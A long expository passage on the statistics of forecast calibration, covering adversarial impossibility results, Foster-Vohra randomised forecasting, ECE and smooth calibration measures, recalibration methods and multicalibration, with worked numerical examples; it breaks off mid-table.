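Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can. Oakes lets the probability of rain depend on the forecast so that the two are never equal. For example, it rains with probability 10% after a forecast of 90%, so the frequency of rain among the days with that forecast approaches 10%.

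In Dawid's even simpler version, from the same year, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Here is what happens to the forecaster who uses (r + 1)/(n + 2).

| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | Rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | Rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | Rain |

It rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 1/2. The same construction works against any forecaster that follows a fixed rule. On days with forecasts below 1/2, the average forecast is below 1/2 but the frequency of rain is 1, while on the remaining days the average forecast is at least 1/2 but the frequency is 0. At least one of these sets of days is infinite, and on that set the gap between the average forecast and the frequency is always at least 1/2.

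The weather doesn't have to react to anything, because anyone who knows the forecaster's rule can work out the whole sequence in advance. In the table, it rains every second day. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster gives probability zero to the set of all sequences on which it would fail to be calibrated.

Schervish showed that uncountably many sequences defeat any given forecaster, and that uncountably many defeat all computable forecasters at once. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid answered that the sequences that defeat every computable forecaster must still be rare in some sense, since every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them probability zero. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, replies using a different, topological sense of rarity.

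Belot's proof uses a game in which two players take turns to write the weather record, each adding as many days as they like. Player 1 wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the infinite record, and Player 2 wants it not to be. On every turn, Player 2 adds rain on days when the forecast is below 1/2 and dry weather on the others, until the average error on one of these two sets of days is at least 1/4. If the record so far was perfectly calibrated on both sets, adding as many days as it already has is enough. Player 1 can then reduce the error, but Player 2 will raise it to at least 1/4 again on the next turn, so it never settles at zero. Topologists call a property typical if Player 2 can always force it in this way.

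Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires people to be certain of succeeding at a task where failure is typical. That is uncomfortable, but "typical" here doesn't mean "likely". Player 2 could also alternate long spells of rain with even longer droughts, so in a typical sequence the overall frequency of rain never stabilizes either. If we expect the weather to have stable frequencies, we already expect it to be atypical in this sense.

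### How randomising defeats the adversary

The adversary wins because it knows which side of 1/2 the forecast will fall on. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses its forecasts partly at random can be calibrated whatever the weather. Sergiu Hart (2022) writes in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the result without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true". Foster and Vohra had written it up by 1991, but no journal published it until 1998.

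*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the rules of the game. Each day the forecaster chooses a probability for each possible forecast. The adversary sees these probabilities and decides how likely rain will be. The forecaster then draws its forecast, so the weather can depend on the whole history but not on that day's draw. This restriction is essential because an adversary that saw the number drawn could still make it rain exactly when that number was below 1/2.

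One method, due to Foster, requires only the forecaster's own record. Suppose the possible forecasts are 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, and the allowed error is five percentage points. The method then works as follows.

1. For each forecast, it looks up the frequency of rain on the days when it used that forecast. If some forecast is within its tolerance, or the forecaster has never used it, the forecaster uses it today.
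2. Otherwise every forecast has seen either too much rain or too little. The 5% forecast can only have seen too much, since its tolerance reaches down to zero, and the 95% forecast can only have seen too little. Somewhere in between there must be two neighbours, the lower with too much rain and the higher with too little.
3. It chooses between these two neighbours at random, usually picking the one with the smaller error.

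The third step works because rain and dry weather each help one neighbour and harm the other. Suppose it rained on 13 of the 20 days with a forecast of 45% and on 9 of the 20 days with a forecast of 55%. The limit for both is 50%, or 10 wet days, so the first has an excess of 3 and the second a shortfall of 1. The forecaster chooses 45% with probability 1/4 and 55% with probability 3/4. If it rains, either the excess rises to 3.5 or the shortfall falls to 0.5. The sum of their squares is 10 today, and its expected value tomorrow is

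¼ (3.5² + 1²) + ¾ (3² + 0.5²) = 10.25

If it stays dry, the expected value is

¼ (2.5² + 1²) + ¾ (3² + 1.5²) = 10.25

Whatever the adversary chooses, the sum of squares grows on average by at most a fixed amount per day, so after T days the excesses and shortfalls are at most of order √T. The error beyond the tolerance, as a share of all days, therefore shrinks like 1/√T, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate.

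They also show that the forecaster can win without randomising if it may announce two neighbouring probabilities, as in "45 to 55%", and an evaluator counts only the one closer to the outcome. With ten possible forecasts, the error beyond the tolerance is then at most 10/T after T days, or 0.01 after 1,000 days.

Hart's own proof, from 1995, reverses the order of play by first supposing that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. The forecaster could then calculate the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest allowed value. Rounding to multiples of 10% causes an error of at most five points, and over enough days chance adds at most another five. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the adversary. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game where both players may randomise, the forecaster must then have a single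 strategy that guarantees the same error bound against every adversary. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/N. An error of 10% therefore requires 1,000 days under this bound, and an error of 1% requires a million days, or more than 2,700 years.

### The best known error rates

Computer scientists usually measure the total error over T days. For each forecast value, they take the difference between the number of wet days and the number the forecasts predicted, and add up these differences. Hart's bound corresponds to a total of the order of T^(2/3), as Foster and Vohra's work had already given. Nobody improved on this for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan and colleagues, 2024) then lowered the bound, but by an unspecified amount and without an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with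 O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an efficient algorithm, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, about 0.6629. Ignoring constant factors, this exponent lowers the bound on total error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500.

Dagan and colleagues also proved that an adversary can force an error of order T^0.54389, so the best possible exponent lies between 0.544 and 0.663.

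Part of the difficulty comes from how calibration error is measured. If it rains on half of T days, a forecaster who always says 50% has no calibration error. If the forecaster instead varies the forecasts slightly so that no two are equal, each day forms its own group and the total error jumps to about T/2. Smooth calibration error avoids this by treating nearby forecasts almost alike. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, settled the best rate for this measure, which is of order √T.

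An adversary who tosses a fair coin every day cannot force an error that large, because the forecaster can cancel past errors with slightly biased forecasts that add little new error. Ji and Gu's adversary makes such corrections add more error. When it has rained more than the forecasts predicted, the adversary makes further rain more likely, so the forecaster can catch up only by forecasting a still higher chance of rain. Its high forecasts then become too high, which increases the measured error. If the forecaster lets the accumulated difference reach √T/3, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on (or never again, if it has rained less than predicted), and the forecaster can never reduce the difference.

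With the smooth measure, the forecaster doesn't need to randomise either. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic method from 2025 for which the total change needed to make its forecasts perfectly calibrated is at most 2√T + 1 on any sequence. Over 10,000 days, that is an average of at most about 0.02 per forecast. The adversary that made it rain whenever the forecast was below 1/2 relied on treating 0.499 and 0.5 as completely different forecasts. Changing every forecast in the table above to exactly 1/2 would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated, and the changes would total only about 2 over 10,000 days.

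### Calibrated without knowing anything

Foster's method uses no barometer, satellite or theory of the weather, and it would be just as well calibrated on stock prices or coin tosses. So calibration given the output, however long the record, does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. Researchers have extended the guarantee to selection rules fixed in advance, so calibration on the cases picked out by a few such rules is not proof of knowledge either.

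The forecasts are also hard to read as degrees of belief. In the example, the forecaster says 55% with probability 3/4 because it rained too rarely on the days it had earlier forecast 55%, and nothing about tomorrow's weather makes 55% more credible than 45%. Unlike Dawid's forecaster, which expects to be calibrated because of what it believes about the weather, Foster's is calibrated without believing anything. The method does not by itself guarantee refinement. For the Markov chain, it might forecast about 40% every day, where a forecaster who used the previous day's weather would say 70% or 20%.

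### Calibration averaged over the prior

Bayesian statisticians have another reason to expect calibration, which does not require an infinite sequence. Andrew Gelman (2012), in *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics*, wrote about it after the statistician Larry Wasserman called the election forecaster Nate Silver a frequentist because Silver's book stresses calibration. Gelman replied that Bayesian forecasts should satisfy

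E[Y | p̂] = p̂

where Y is a new outcome and p̂ is the forecast from the posterior, the probabilities that result from updating the prior on the data. This is calibration given the output, with the average taken over everything the model leaves uncertain, including the values of its unknown parameters.

For example, after a single day of data, the forecaster who starts with all probabilities of rain equally likely forecasts rain with probability 2/3 if that day was wet and 1/3 if it was dry. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated over many places whose daily probabilities of rain are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rainier places are overrepresented among those where the first day was wet, so it rains on the second day in exactly 2/3 of them. It rains on the second day in 1/3 of the places where the first day was dry.

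The forecaster is not calibrated in any one of these places. Where the probability of rain is always 0.2, it rains on 20% of second days whether the forecast was 2/3 or 1/3, and the average forecast is 0.4. Gelman says the frequentist requirement must hold for each value of the unknown parameter, and this forecaster fails it. With more data, the forecasts in that place would approach 0.2.

Wasserman answered that checking forecasts involves no parameter, because we compare the announced probabilities with how often it rained. Gelman regards such checks as Bayesian because nobody knows the parameter. They agree that forecasters should make these checks, and their disagreement matters mainly for what someone can guarantee in advance. A Bayesian can guarantee calibration on average over the prior, but that helps us only if the prior resembles the range of places we will encounter. With a single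 place and little data, we are like someone watching one run of the hidden coin.

The statistician Donald Rubin uses "conditional calibration" to mean something else, a way of judging statistical procedures after the data have been observed. In the tradition of Jerzy Neyman, 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin (2019) asks why we should care how a procedure would perform under true values that could not have produced the data we observed.

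Rubin therefore simulates many data sets under each of a list of possible truths. For each truth, he records how well calibrated the procedure is and what share of the simulated data sets closely match the real data. Suppose it rained on three of ten days, and we count any simulated record with two to four wet days as a match. If the daily probability of rain is 0.3, about 70% of simulated records match, but if it is 0.8, fewer than 1% do. Rubin plots calibration against the match rate and gives little weight to calibration failures where few data sets match. A full Bayesian analysis would keep only exact matches and weight the possible truths by a prior, which Rubin thinks often has weak justification. His condition selects among possible truths, whereas conditional calibration in the earlier sections selects among cases.

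## From checked forecasts to new inputs of the same kind

Many forecasters in use today never receive the steady feedback that Dawid's theorem and Foster's method require. Developers build a model from past cases, check it on a batch of other cases, and then apply it to new inputs, so any trust in the new forecasts has to come from that check.

### One more case from the same source

The check uses held-out cases, whose outcomes are known but which the developers did not use to build the forecaster. Suppose 400 of them received a forecast of 0.8, and the event occurred in 320 of those 400. A new input then also receives a forecast of 0.8. To apply this frequency to the new case, we need an assumption about how it relates to the others. The usual assumption is that all the cases, including the new one, are independent random draws from the same population. A weaker one is exchangeability,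 the judgement that the order of the cases carries no information.

If the 401 outcomes are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its probability of being a 1 is the share of 1s among them. That share is 321/401 (0.800) if the event occurs in the new case and 320/401 (0.798) if it does not. In *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting*, Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov propose announcing both numbers. They show that announcing a small set of probabilities in this way guarantees calibration, in a sense they define precisely, even over a finite record, and that no method that announces a single probability can guarantee this.

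The gap between the two numbers shows how much evidence there is. If only four earlier cases were similar, and the event occurred in three of them, the forecaster would have to announce 3/5 and 4/5. Someone still has to decide which cases are similar, so the reference class problem remains, but a class that is too narrow produces a wide gap. Vovk and colleagues tried the method on 9,298 handwritten digits, grouping images by the label of their nearest match. The program misread 4.25% of them, and the error probabilities it announced averaged between 4.07% and 4.19%, a difference well within the range of chance.

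No calculation on the sample can show that the new case is exchangeable with it. If a hospital checks a random half of last year's patients, the random draw makes the other half comparable, but not next year's patients, who weren't in the draw. Exchangeability can fail if conditions change (discussed in a separate section). And if outcomes depend on a common cause, as with the hidden coin, 400 cases can provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

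### How many samples would mislead

Höltgen gives a bound in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that requires only counting. Let the error of a forecast be the forecast minus the outcome, so that errors in opposite directions can cancel. Take a finite population of cases and consider every possible sample of d cases from it. The share of samples whose average error differs from the population's by at least e, in a given direction, is at most

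exp(−de²/2)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For numbers between a and b, drawn without replacement, the share is at most exp(−2de²/(b − a)²). Errors lie between −1 and 1, so (b − a)² is 4.

Suppose a model's forecasts are 0.2 too high on average in the population. A sample in which they are at most 0.05 too high on average differs from the population by at least 0.15. At most exp(−2.25), or about 10.5%, of samples of size d = 200 are that misleading (Höltgen writes "less than 10%"). With d = 500, the share is at most 0.4%. The real shares are often much smaller than these limits. For example, if every forecast is 0.8 and the event occurs in 60% of a large population, fewer than one in 100,000 samples of 200 would have a frequency of 75% or more.

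The bound concerns the average signed error, so it can support only the claim that the average forecast equals the average outcome, not that the forecasts are calibrated at each value. To check the 0.9 forecasts, for example, an evaluator has to apply the bound to them alone, with d equal to their number in the sample.

How often people use the same sample also matters. Suppose developers test 1,000 models whose forecasts are all 0.2 too high on 500 held-out cases, and keep those that look nearly right. Under the bound, as many as three or four could pass on average, and an evaluator who saw only those would think they were good. A developer who selects models on a held-out sample is starting to fit to it, and needs a fresh sample for the final check.

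### A model that memorises

In the extreme case, a model simply stores the outcome of every training case. If it sees one of those inputs again, it forecasts 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so on the training cases it is perfectly calibrated and as sharp as possible. For a new input, it copies the outcome of the most similar stored case. If these copies are wrong in 20% of new cases, the average gap between forecast and frequency is also 20%, which no one could have learned from the model's record on the training cases. The two figures match because, when all forecasts are 0 or 1, the gap at each forecast value equals the share of those forecasts that are wrong.

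In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) observed a neural network moving towards this state. They trained it to distinguish cars from trucks by showing it the same 10,000 images 100 times. Early on, it misclassified more than 20% of new images, but its calibration error was below 0.05 on both training and new images. As it fit the training images more closely, it began to give most of its answers a probability of 0.9 or more. By the end, its calibration error was near zero on the training images, but on new images it was close to the share it misclassified. A network trained on fresh images throughout stayed well calibrated on new ones.

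The same thing happens with newer training methods. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise images with several algorithms. With Muon, a recent one, the calibration error fell almost to zero on the training data but remained high on the test data.

Training data can sometimes be used to check calibration. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) prove in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* that if the models under consideration are simple enough, calibration on the training sample will be close to calibration in the population for all of them at once. A logistic regression with a few inputs and many training cases meets this condition. But a linear model with more adjustable weights than training cases can fit any outcomes, even coin tosses, so its fit to the training data is no evidence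 about new cases. The model's complexity doesn't matter with a held-out sample, because the evaluator is checking one fixed forecaster.

### Measuring calibration error

Evaluators usually begin with a calibration curve, which machine learning calls a reliability diagram. They sort the held-out cases into bins by forecast, and the frequency of events in each bin varies by chance. If 400 independent cases each have a probability of 0.8, the number of events has a variance of 400 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 64 and a standard deviation of 8, so the standard error of the frequency is 8/400 = 0.02. Frequencies within two standard errors, from about 0.76 to 0.84, are therefore consistent with perfect calibration. Halving the standard error would take 1,600 cases.

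The most common summary of the diagram is the binned estimate of the expected calibration error, or ECE. If bin k contains nₖ of the n cases, with average forecast pₖ and frequency qₖ, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |qₖ − pₖ|

This number depends heavily on the bins. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 4,000 slightly different forecasts, all very close to 0.8, chance alone produces a gap in every bin. These gaps cannot cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

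| Number of bins | Cases per bin | Average ECE of the perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.32 |

Wide bins, by contrast, can hide miscalibration, as they did for the exaggerating forecaster. A reported ECE can therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to interpret without the number of cases and bins.

A better formula cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose a model's forecasts all lie near 0.5 and never repeat. In one population a fair coin decides each outcome, so the model is calibrated. In another, a hidden list fixes the outcome for every possible forecast, perhaps 1 for 0.50001 and 0 for 0.50002, with ones and zeros scattered at random. The frequency at each forecast is then 0 or 1, and the average squared gap between forecast and frequency is about 0.25. But as long as no forecast occurs twice,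 samples from the two populations look the same, so any estimate of the squared gap must be off by at least about 0.125 for one of them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states more generally that if a model's forecasts can take every value in some interval around c, any estimator will be off on average by at least c(1 − c)/2 for some population, however large the sample.

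An evaluator has to assume that frequencies do not vary wildly between neighbouring forecasts. Chatterjee and Barber's measure uses this assumption without bins. They sort the cases by forecast, multiply each case's error by the next case's error, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If all its forecasts are 0.1 too high, the products average about 0.01. On average the measure never exceeds the true squared error, and it is much lower only if the frequencies are very irregular. With 10,000 forecasts near 0.8, their test at the 5% level rejects calibration when the measure exceeds about 0.0064, so it would usually detect an error of 0.1. In their experiments it performed about as well as the kernel tests of Widmann and colleagues, which compare all pairs of cases and give more weight to pairs with similar forecasts.

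Tiny changes in the forecasts can also change ECE a lot, even when we know the population exactly. Suppose that half of all days are wet, and that a model gives rain a probability of 0.499 on every wet day and 0.501 on every dry day. Its ECE is 0.501, but if it gave 0.5 every day, its ECE would be zero.

Smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts almost alike, avoids such jumps. It is the largest value of

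E[(Y − f)η(f)]

over all functions η that take values between −1 and 1 and never change by more than the forecast does. We can think of η as the weight that an evaluator attaches to each forecast when looking for errors. With unrestricted weights, the largest value would be the ECE. In the example, the evaluator would choose +1 at 0.499 and −1 at 0.501. The smooth measure allows these two weights to differ by only 0.002, so its value is ½ × 0.501 × 0.002, or about 0.0005.

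*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes judging such measures against the smallest average change to a model's forecasts that would make it perfectly calibrated. Here that distance is 0.001, because changing every forecast to 0.5 is enough. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard even for someone who knows the whole population, and that the sample needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs. Smooth calibration error is much easier to estimate, but it determines the distance only roughly. If the smooth error is s, the distance is at most 4√(2s), so a smooth error of 0.0001 guarantees only a distance below 0.057. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses this relation to show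 that models trained with a common penalty against overly complex fits are close to calibrated.

A model that is close to a calibrated one does not always help its user. With the model above, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) describes the trade-off, in which the ECE cannot be reliably estimated from samples, while a small distance from calibration does not guarantee good decisions. In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) want a measure that supports decisions, is easy to estimate, is stable under small changes and extends to more than two outcomes, but they know of none that does all four.

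### Why training tends to calibrate a model

Developers typically train a model to have a low average loss under a proper scoring rule such as squared error. They do not usually aim for calibration, but many models end up calibrated anyway. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains why.

Their starting point is that replacing miscalibrated forecasts with the right frequencies improves the score, as it would have for The Weather Channel. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its forecasts would lower its expected loss. So if training could make any such relabelling, and has already made all the improvements available this way, the model is perfectly calibrated.

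A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and gives each group a forecast, can change any of these forecasts separately. A neural network can't make every such change, but a few extra layers are enough for a smooth one, in which similar forecasts change by similar amounts. Błasiok and colleagues prove that if no smooth change would lower the expected squared error by more than g, the smooth calibration error is at most √g, or 0.02 when g is 0.0004. They conjecture that well-trained networks satisfy this condition, because developers who could lower the loss noticeably by adding a layer would already have done so.

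Logistic regression is less flexible, since its forecasts must follow an S-shaped curve. In one counterexample, half of the cases have outcome 0 and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have outcome 1 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. Outcome 1 never occurs for inputs below −1, always occurs above 1, and occurs half the time in between. The best-fitting curve rises through 0.5 at an input of 0 and reaches about 0.81 at an input of 1, so just below 1 its forecasts are about 30 percentage points too high. A forecaster who always said 0.5 would be calibrated but would have a higher loss. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, nevertheless claimed that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimizes a proper loss.

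The argument also requires a low loss on new cases, but training only lowers the loss on the training cases. The memorising model has no training loss, yet a simple relabelling, such as changing every 1 to 0.8, would greatly improve its forecasts for new inputs. This difference helps explain some findings about neural networks that once seemed contradictory. Carrell and colleagues recount that researchers found small networks reasonably calibrated in 2005, larger ones overconfident in 2017, and the newest ones calibrated again in 2021. According to Błasiok and colleagues, developers trained the 2017 generation to fit small datasets completely, whereas later models learned from so much data that lowering the training loss was almost the same as lowering the loss on new cases. On this account, a model's calibration depends less on its date than on how closely it has fitted a limited set of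 examples, and the recent results with Muon suggest the same.

### Recalibrating on held-out cases

If a trained model is miscalibrated, its developers can learn a correction from a held-out sample and apply it to all later forecasts. They need a second held-out sample to check the result. One popular correction, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number, T. For a yes-or-no event, it replaces the odds of each forecast with their Tth root. With T = 2, a forecast of 0.98 (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 0.875 (odds of 7 to 1). Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on the first held-out sample. Platt scaling is similar but fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.

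Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original forecast should never lead to a lower corrected one. It starts from the observed frequency in each group and merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. If three groups of 100 cases each, ordered from lowest to highest forecast, have frequencies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, it leaves the first at 0.2 and gives the other two 0.45.

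Gao and colleagues tested isotonic regression on two standard datasets, fitting the correction on 2,000 held-out cases. They then used the forecasts to make decisions with different penalties for false alarms and missed events. The correction lowered the average penalty by about 20% for support vector machines and 12% for boosted decision trees, both of which were badly calibrated beforehand. It made almost no difference to logistic regression, which was already close to calibrated on these data.

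Temperature and Platt scaling often work well, but Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that neither can guarantee calibration for every model and population, even with unlimited held-out data. Both are one-to-one, so they never give the same corrected forecast to two cases whose original forecasts differed. If the model's forecasts never repeat, the corrected ones never repeat either, and the sample cannot reveal the frequency at any of them. Attempts to estimate the ECE fail for the same reason.

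Rounding removes the obstacle. In histogram binning, developers use some held-out cases to divide the range of forecasts into bins that are about equally full, and use the rest to find the frequency of the event in each bin. For a new input, the corrected forecast is the frequency in its bin. Since there are now only a few possible forecasts, each has many cases behind it. Gupta and colleagues prove that with B bins and at least N cases in each, all the corrected forecasts are, with probability at least 1 − α, within

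√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N

of the true frequencies, where V is the variance of the outcomes in the bin and can't exceed 1/4. With ten bins, 1,000 cases in each and α = 0.1, this is at most about 0.07. The true errors will usually be much smaller, since the standard error in such a bin is at most 0.016.

The guarantee holds for any model, however frequencies vary with its forecasts, as long as the held-out and new cases are random draws from one population. Binning loses some refinement, because all inputs in a bin receive the same forecast. More bins would reduce this loss but leave fewer cases to support each forecast.

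Recalibration that works overall can leave errors in the cases that matter most. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) studies forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as one for tomorrow's electricity price. A standard method corrects the stated percentiles. If the price falls below the forecast's 10% point on 20% of days, that point becomes the 20% point. The method applies the same correction every day, and in the paper's experiments it did not make forecasts of negative prices reliable. Wessel and Allen instead divide the possible prices into ranges, correct the shape of the forecast within each range, and rescale so that the average probability of each range matches how often prices fall in it. This greatly improved the calibration of forecasts of negative prices, with almost no loss of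 accuracy.

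## Calibration for groups and for single inputs

A held-out sample can show that about 30% of the patients given a risk of 30% go on to have the event. One of these patients might want to know whether 30% is also the frequency among patients with exactly her age, history and test results. Calibration at each input, the strongest of the four conditions introduced earlier, would require this for every patient. Nobody can check that condition when the inputs are this detailed, so researchers have looked for conditions that come close to it and can still be tested with data.

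### When no input repeats

The invented climate had only four inputs, so a few hundred days of each kind would be enough to check a forecaster on all of them. But when the inputs are hospital records with hundreds of measurements, no two patients have the same record. The data then contain only one outcome for each input, and a single 1 or 0 is consistent with almost any probability.

The hidden list from the previous section causes the same problem here. Suppose a forecaster gives every patient a risk of 30%, and in one population this is correct. In a second population, a list drawn up in advance marks each possible record at random with probability 0.3, and patients will have the event if and only if their records are marked. The forecaster is wrong about everyone in the second population, because each patient's risk is either 0% or 100%, but samples from the two populations look the same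 as long as no record occurs twice.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove this in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*. For any population and any procedure that approves or rejects a forecaster based on a finite sample, there is another population in which the forecaster is badly wrong at every input and the procedure approves it at least as often as in the first. The proof averages the approval rate over all possible lists of marked records. This average equals the rate in the first population, so at least one list must have a rate that high. No training method can guarantee calibration at each input either, because the guarantee would itself serve as a check.

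That theorem concerns outcomes such as temperatures. Gao and colleagues had already proved a similar one for yes-or-no events, on the condition that every input has a probability below 1/(10n²), where n is the size of the sample. With 1,000 held-out cases, each input must have a probability below one in ten million, and the chance that any two cases match is then below 5%. A match would expose the hidden list, because two patients with the same record would always have the same outcome. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) reaches the same threshold, reporting that intervals for the probability at an input can shrink towards zero width only if the effective number of distinct inputs is much smaller than n².

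Gao and colleagues also show that the problem arises outside contrived populations. They generated artificial documents from a topic model so they could calculate the true probability that each document belonged to a given topic. The predictions of a logistic regression trained on these documents were far from the true probabilities on average, yet they were almost perfectly calibrated given the model's output.

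A method that cannot find the exact probability might still give an interval for it. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) considers intervals that contain the probability at a new input in 90% of cases, whatever the population. She proves that when inputs never repeat, such an interval must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, in at least 90% of cases. This is because the method cannot rule out a hidden list that fixes each input's outcome in advance, which would make the probability equal to the outcome.

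Barber's formula for the shortest possible intervals shows how little information they can give. If the event has a probability of 1/2 at every input, their average length is at least 0.9, however large the sample. Someone with no data could do equally well by reporting the interval from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. If the probability is 2% at every input, the bound drops to 0.1, so the intervals can be short only when the outcomes are already nearly predictable.

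It can help to assume, for instance, that patients with similar records have similar risks, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to check and become less useful as the number of measurements grows. Another option is to require a weaker guarantee. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, observe that conditioning on the forecast instead of the inputs avoids the known impossibility results.

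### Randomising the forecast

Zhao and colleagues found that a forecaster who randomises can pass a version of the stronger test. Their outcomes are quantities, and each forecast is a probability distribution. Ordinary calibration means, for example, that the day's maximum temperature falls below the forecast's 10% point on 10% of days and below its median on half of them. They call a forecaster individually calibrated if this holds for each input separately. A forecaster who always gives the same distribution for the same input can achieve this only by giving the true distribution.

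Suppose a forecaster is confident that tomorrow's maximum will be close to 20°C. It draws a number r at random between 0 and 1 and announces a distribution that puts a probability of r below 20°C. If r is 0.1, for example, most of the distribution lies above 20°C. If the maximum is 20°C, it has a 50% chance of falling below the announced median and a 10% chance of falling below the announced 10% point. These frequencies come from the random draw, so an evaluator can check the method with only one outcome per input.

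This changes what the forecasts mean. The same patient could receive a different forecast at each visit, and averaging the forecasts to get a stable one would destroy the individual calibration. A useless forecaster can also pass the test for individual calibration. For example, a forecaster could ignore the weather and announce a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000°C, centred on a point that it draws at random from a bell curve of the same width around 0°C. Half of its medians would be above 670°C or below −670°C. Yet for any temperature on Earth, the chance that it falls below a given percentile of the forecast would be within about four percentage points of the correct value.

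Zhao and colleagues therefore train their models for sharpness as well. In an experiment on crime rates in American communities, models trained with more weight on individual calibration were less sharp but better calibrated on the worst-affected fifth of the test cases, even though the training did not specify which groups to protect. Ordinary recalibration improved overall calibration but did little for such groups.

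They leave yes-or-no events to future work, and randomising faces a basic obstacle there. If it rains on 30% of the days with a certain input, it also rains on 30% of those days on which the forecaster randomly draws a forecast of 50%, so randomising cannot make those forecasts right.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, a condition between the two extremes, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to address discrimination. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts are calibrated for the community, but they shut out the members who would almost certainly repay. Multicalibration requires calibration on a large collection of overlapping groups, which can include a group of just those members if the lender's data identify them.

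This is the calibration on groups defined earlier, with a tolerance α. For each listed group and each forecast v, the frequency of the event among the group's members who receive v must be within α of v. At most a share α of each group's members can be left out of this requirement, to allow for forecasts that too few members receive.

The algorithm needs only frequencies from the data.

1. Start with any forecaster, such as one that always says 50%.
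2. Choose a group and a forecast, and collect the members of the group who have that forecast. Skip them if there are too few to give a reliable frequency.
3. Compare their average forecast with the frequency of the event among them. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all of these forecasts by the difference.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when every group passes at every forecast.

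The algorithm eventually stops, even though correcting one group can spoil the calibration of another, because every correction lowers the Brier score. As with The Weather Channel's forecasts, replacing a forecast v with the frequency q lowers the average squared error on those cases by (q − v)². If those cases make up a share w of the population, the overall score falls by w(q − v)². A forecaster who always says 50% starts with a score of 0.25, and no score can go below zero. If every correction involves at least 1% of the cases and an error of at least 0.05, each one lowers the score by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same argument with the squared distance from the true probabilities, which differs from the Brier score only by a constant.

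We now run the algorithm on the season forecaster from the invented climate, with zero tolerance and two groups: all days, and days with a rising barometer. The true frequencies are 0.1 for summer days with a rising barometer, 0.5 for summer days with a falling one, 0.3 for winter days with a rising one, and 0.7 for winter days with a falling one. The forecasts are listed in the same order.

| Cases checked | Frequency of rain | Forecasts afterwards | Brier score |
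|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.230 |
| Rising days given 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.220 |
| All days given 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.210 |
| Rising days given 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.200 |
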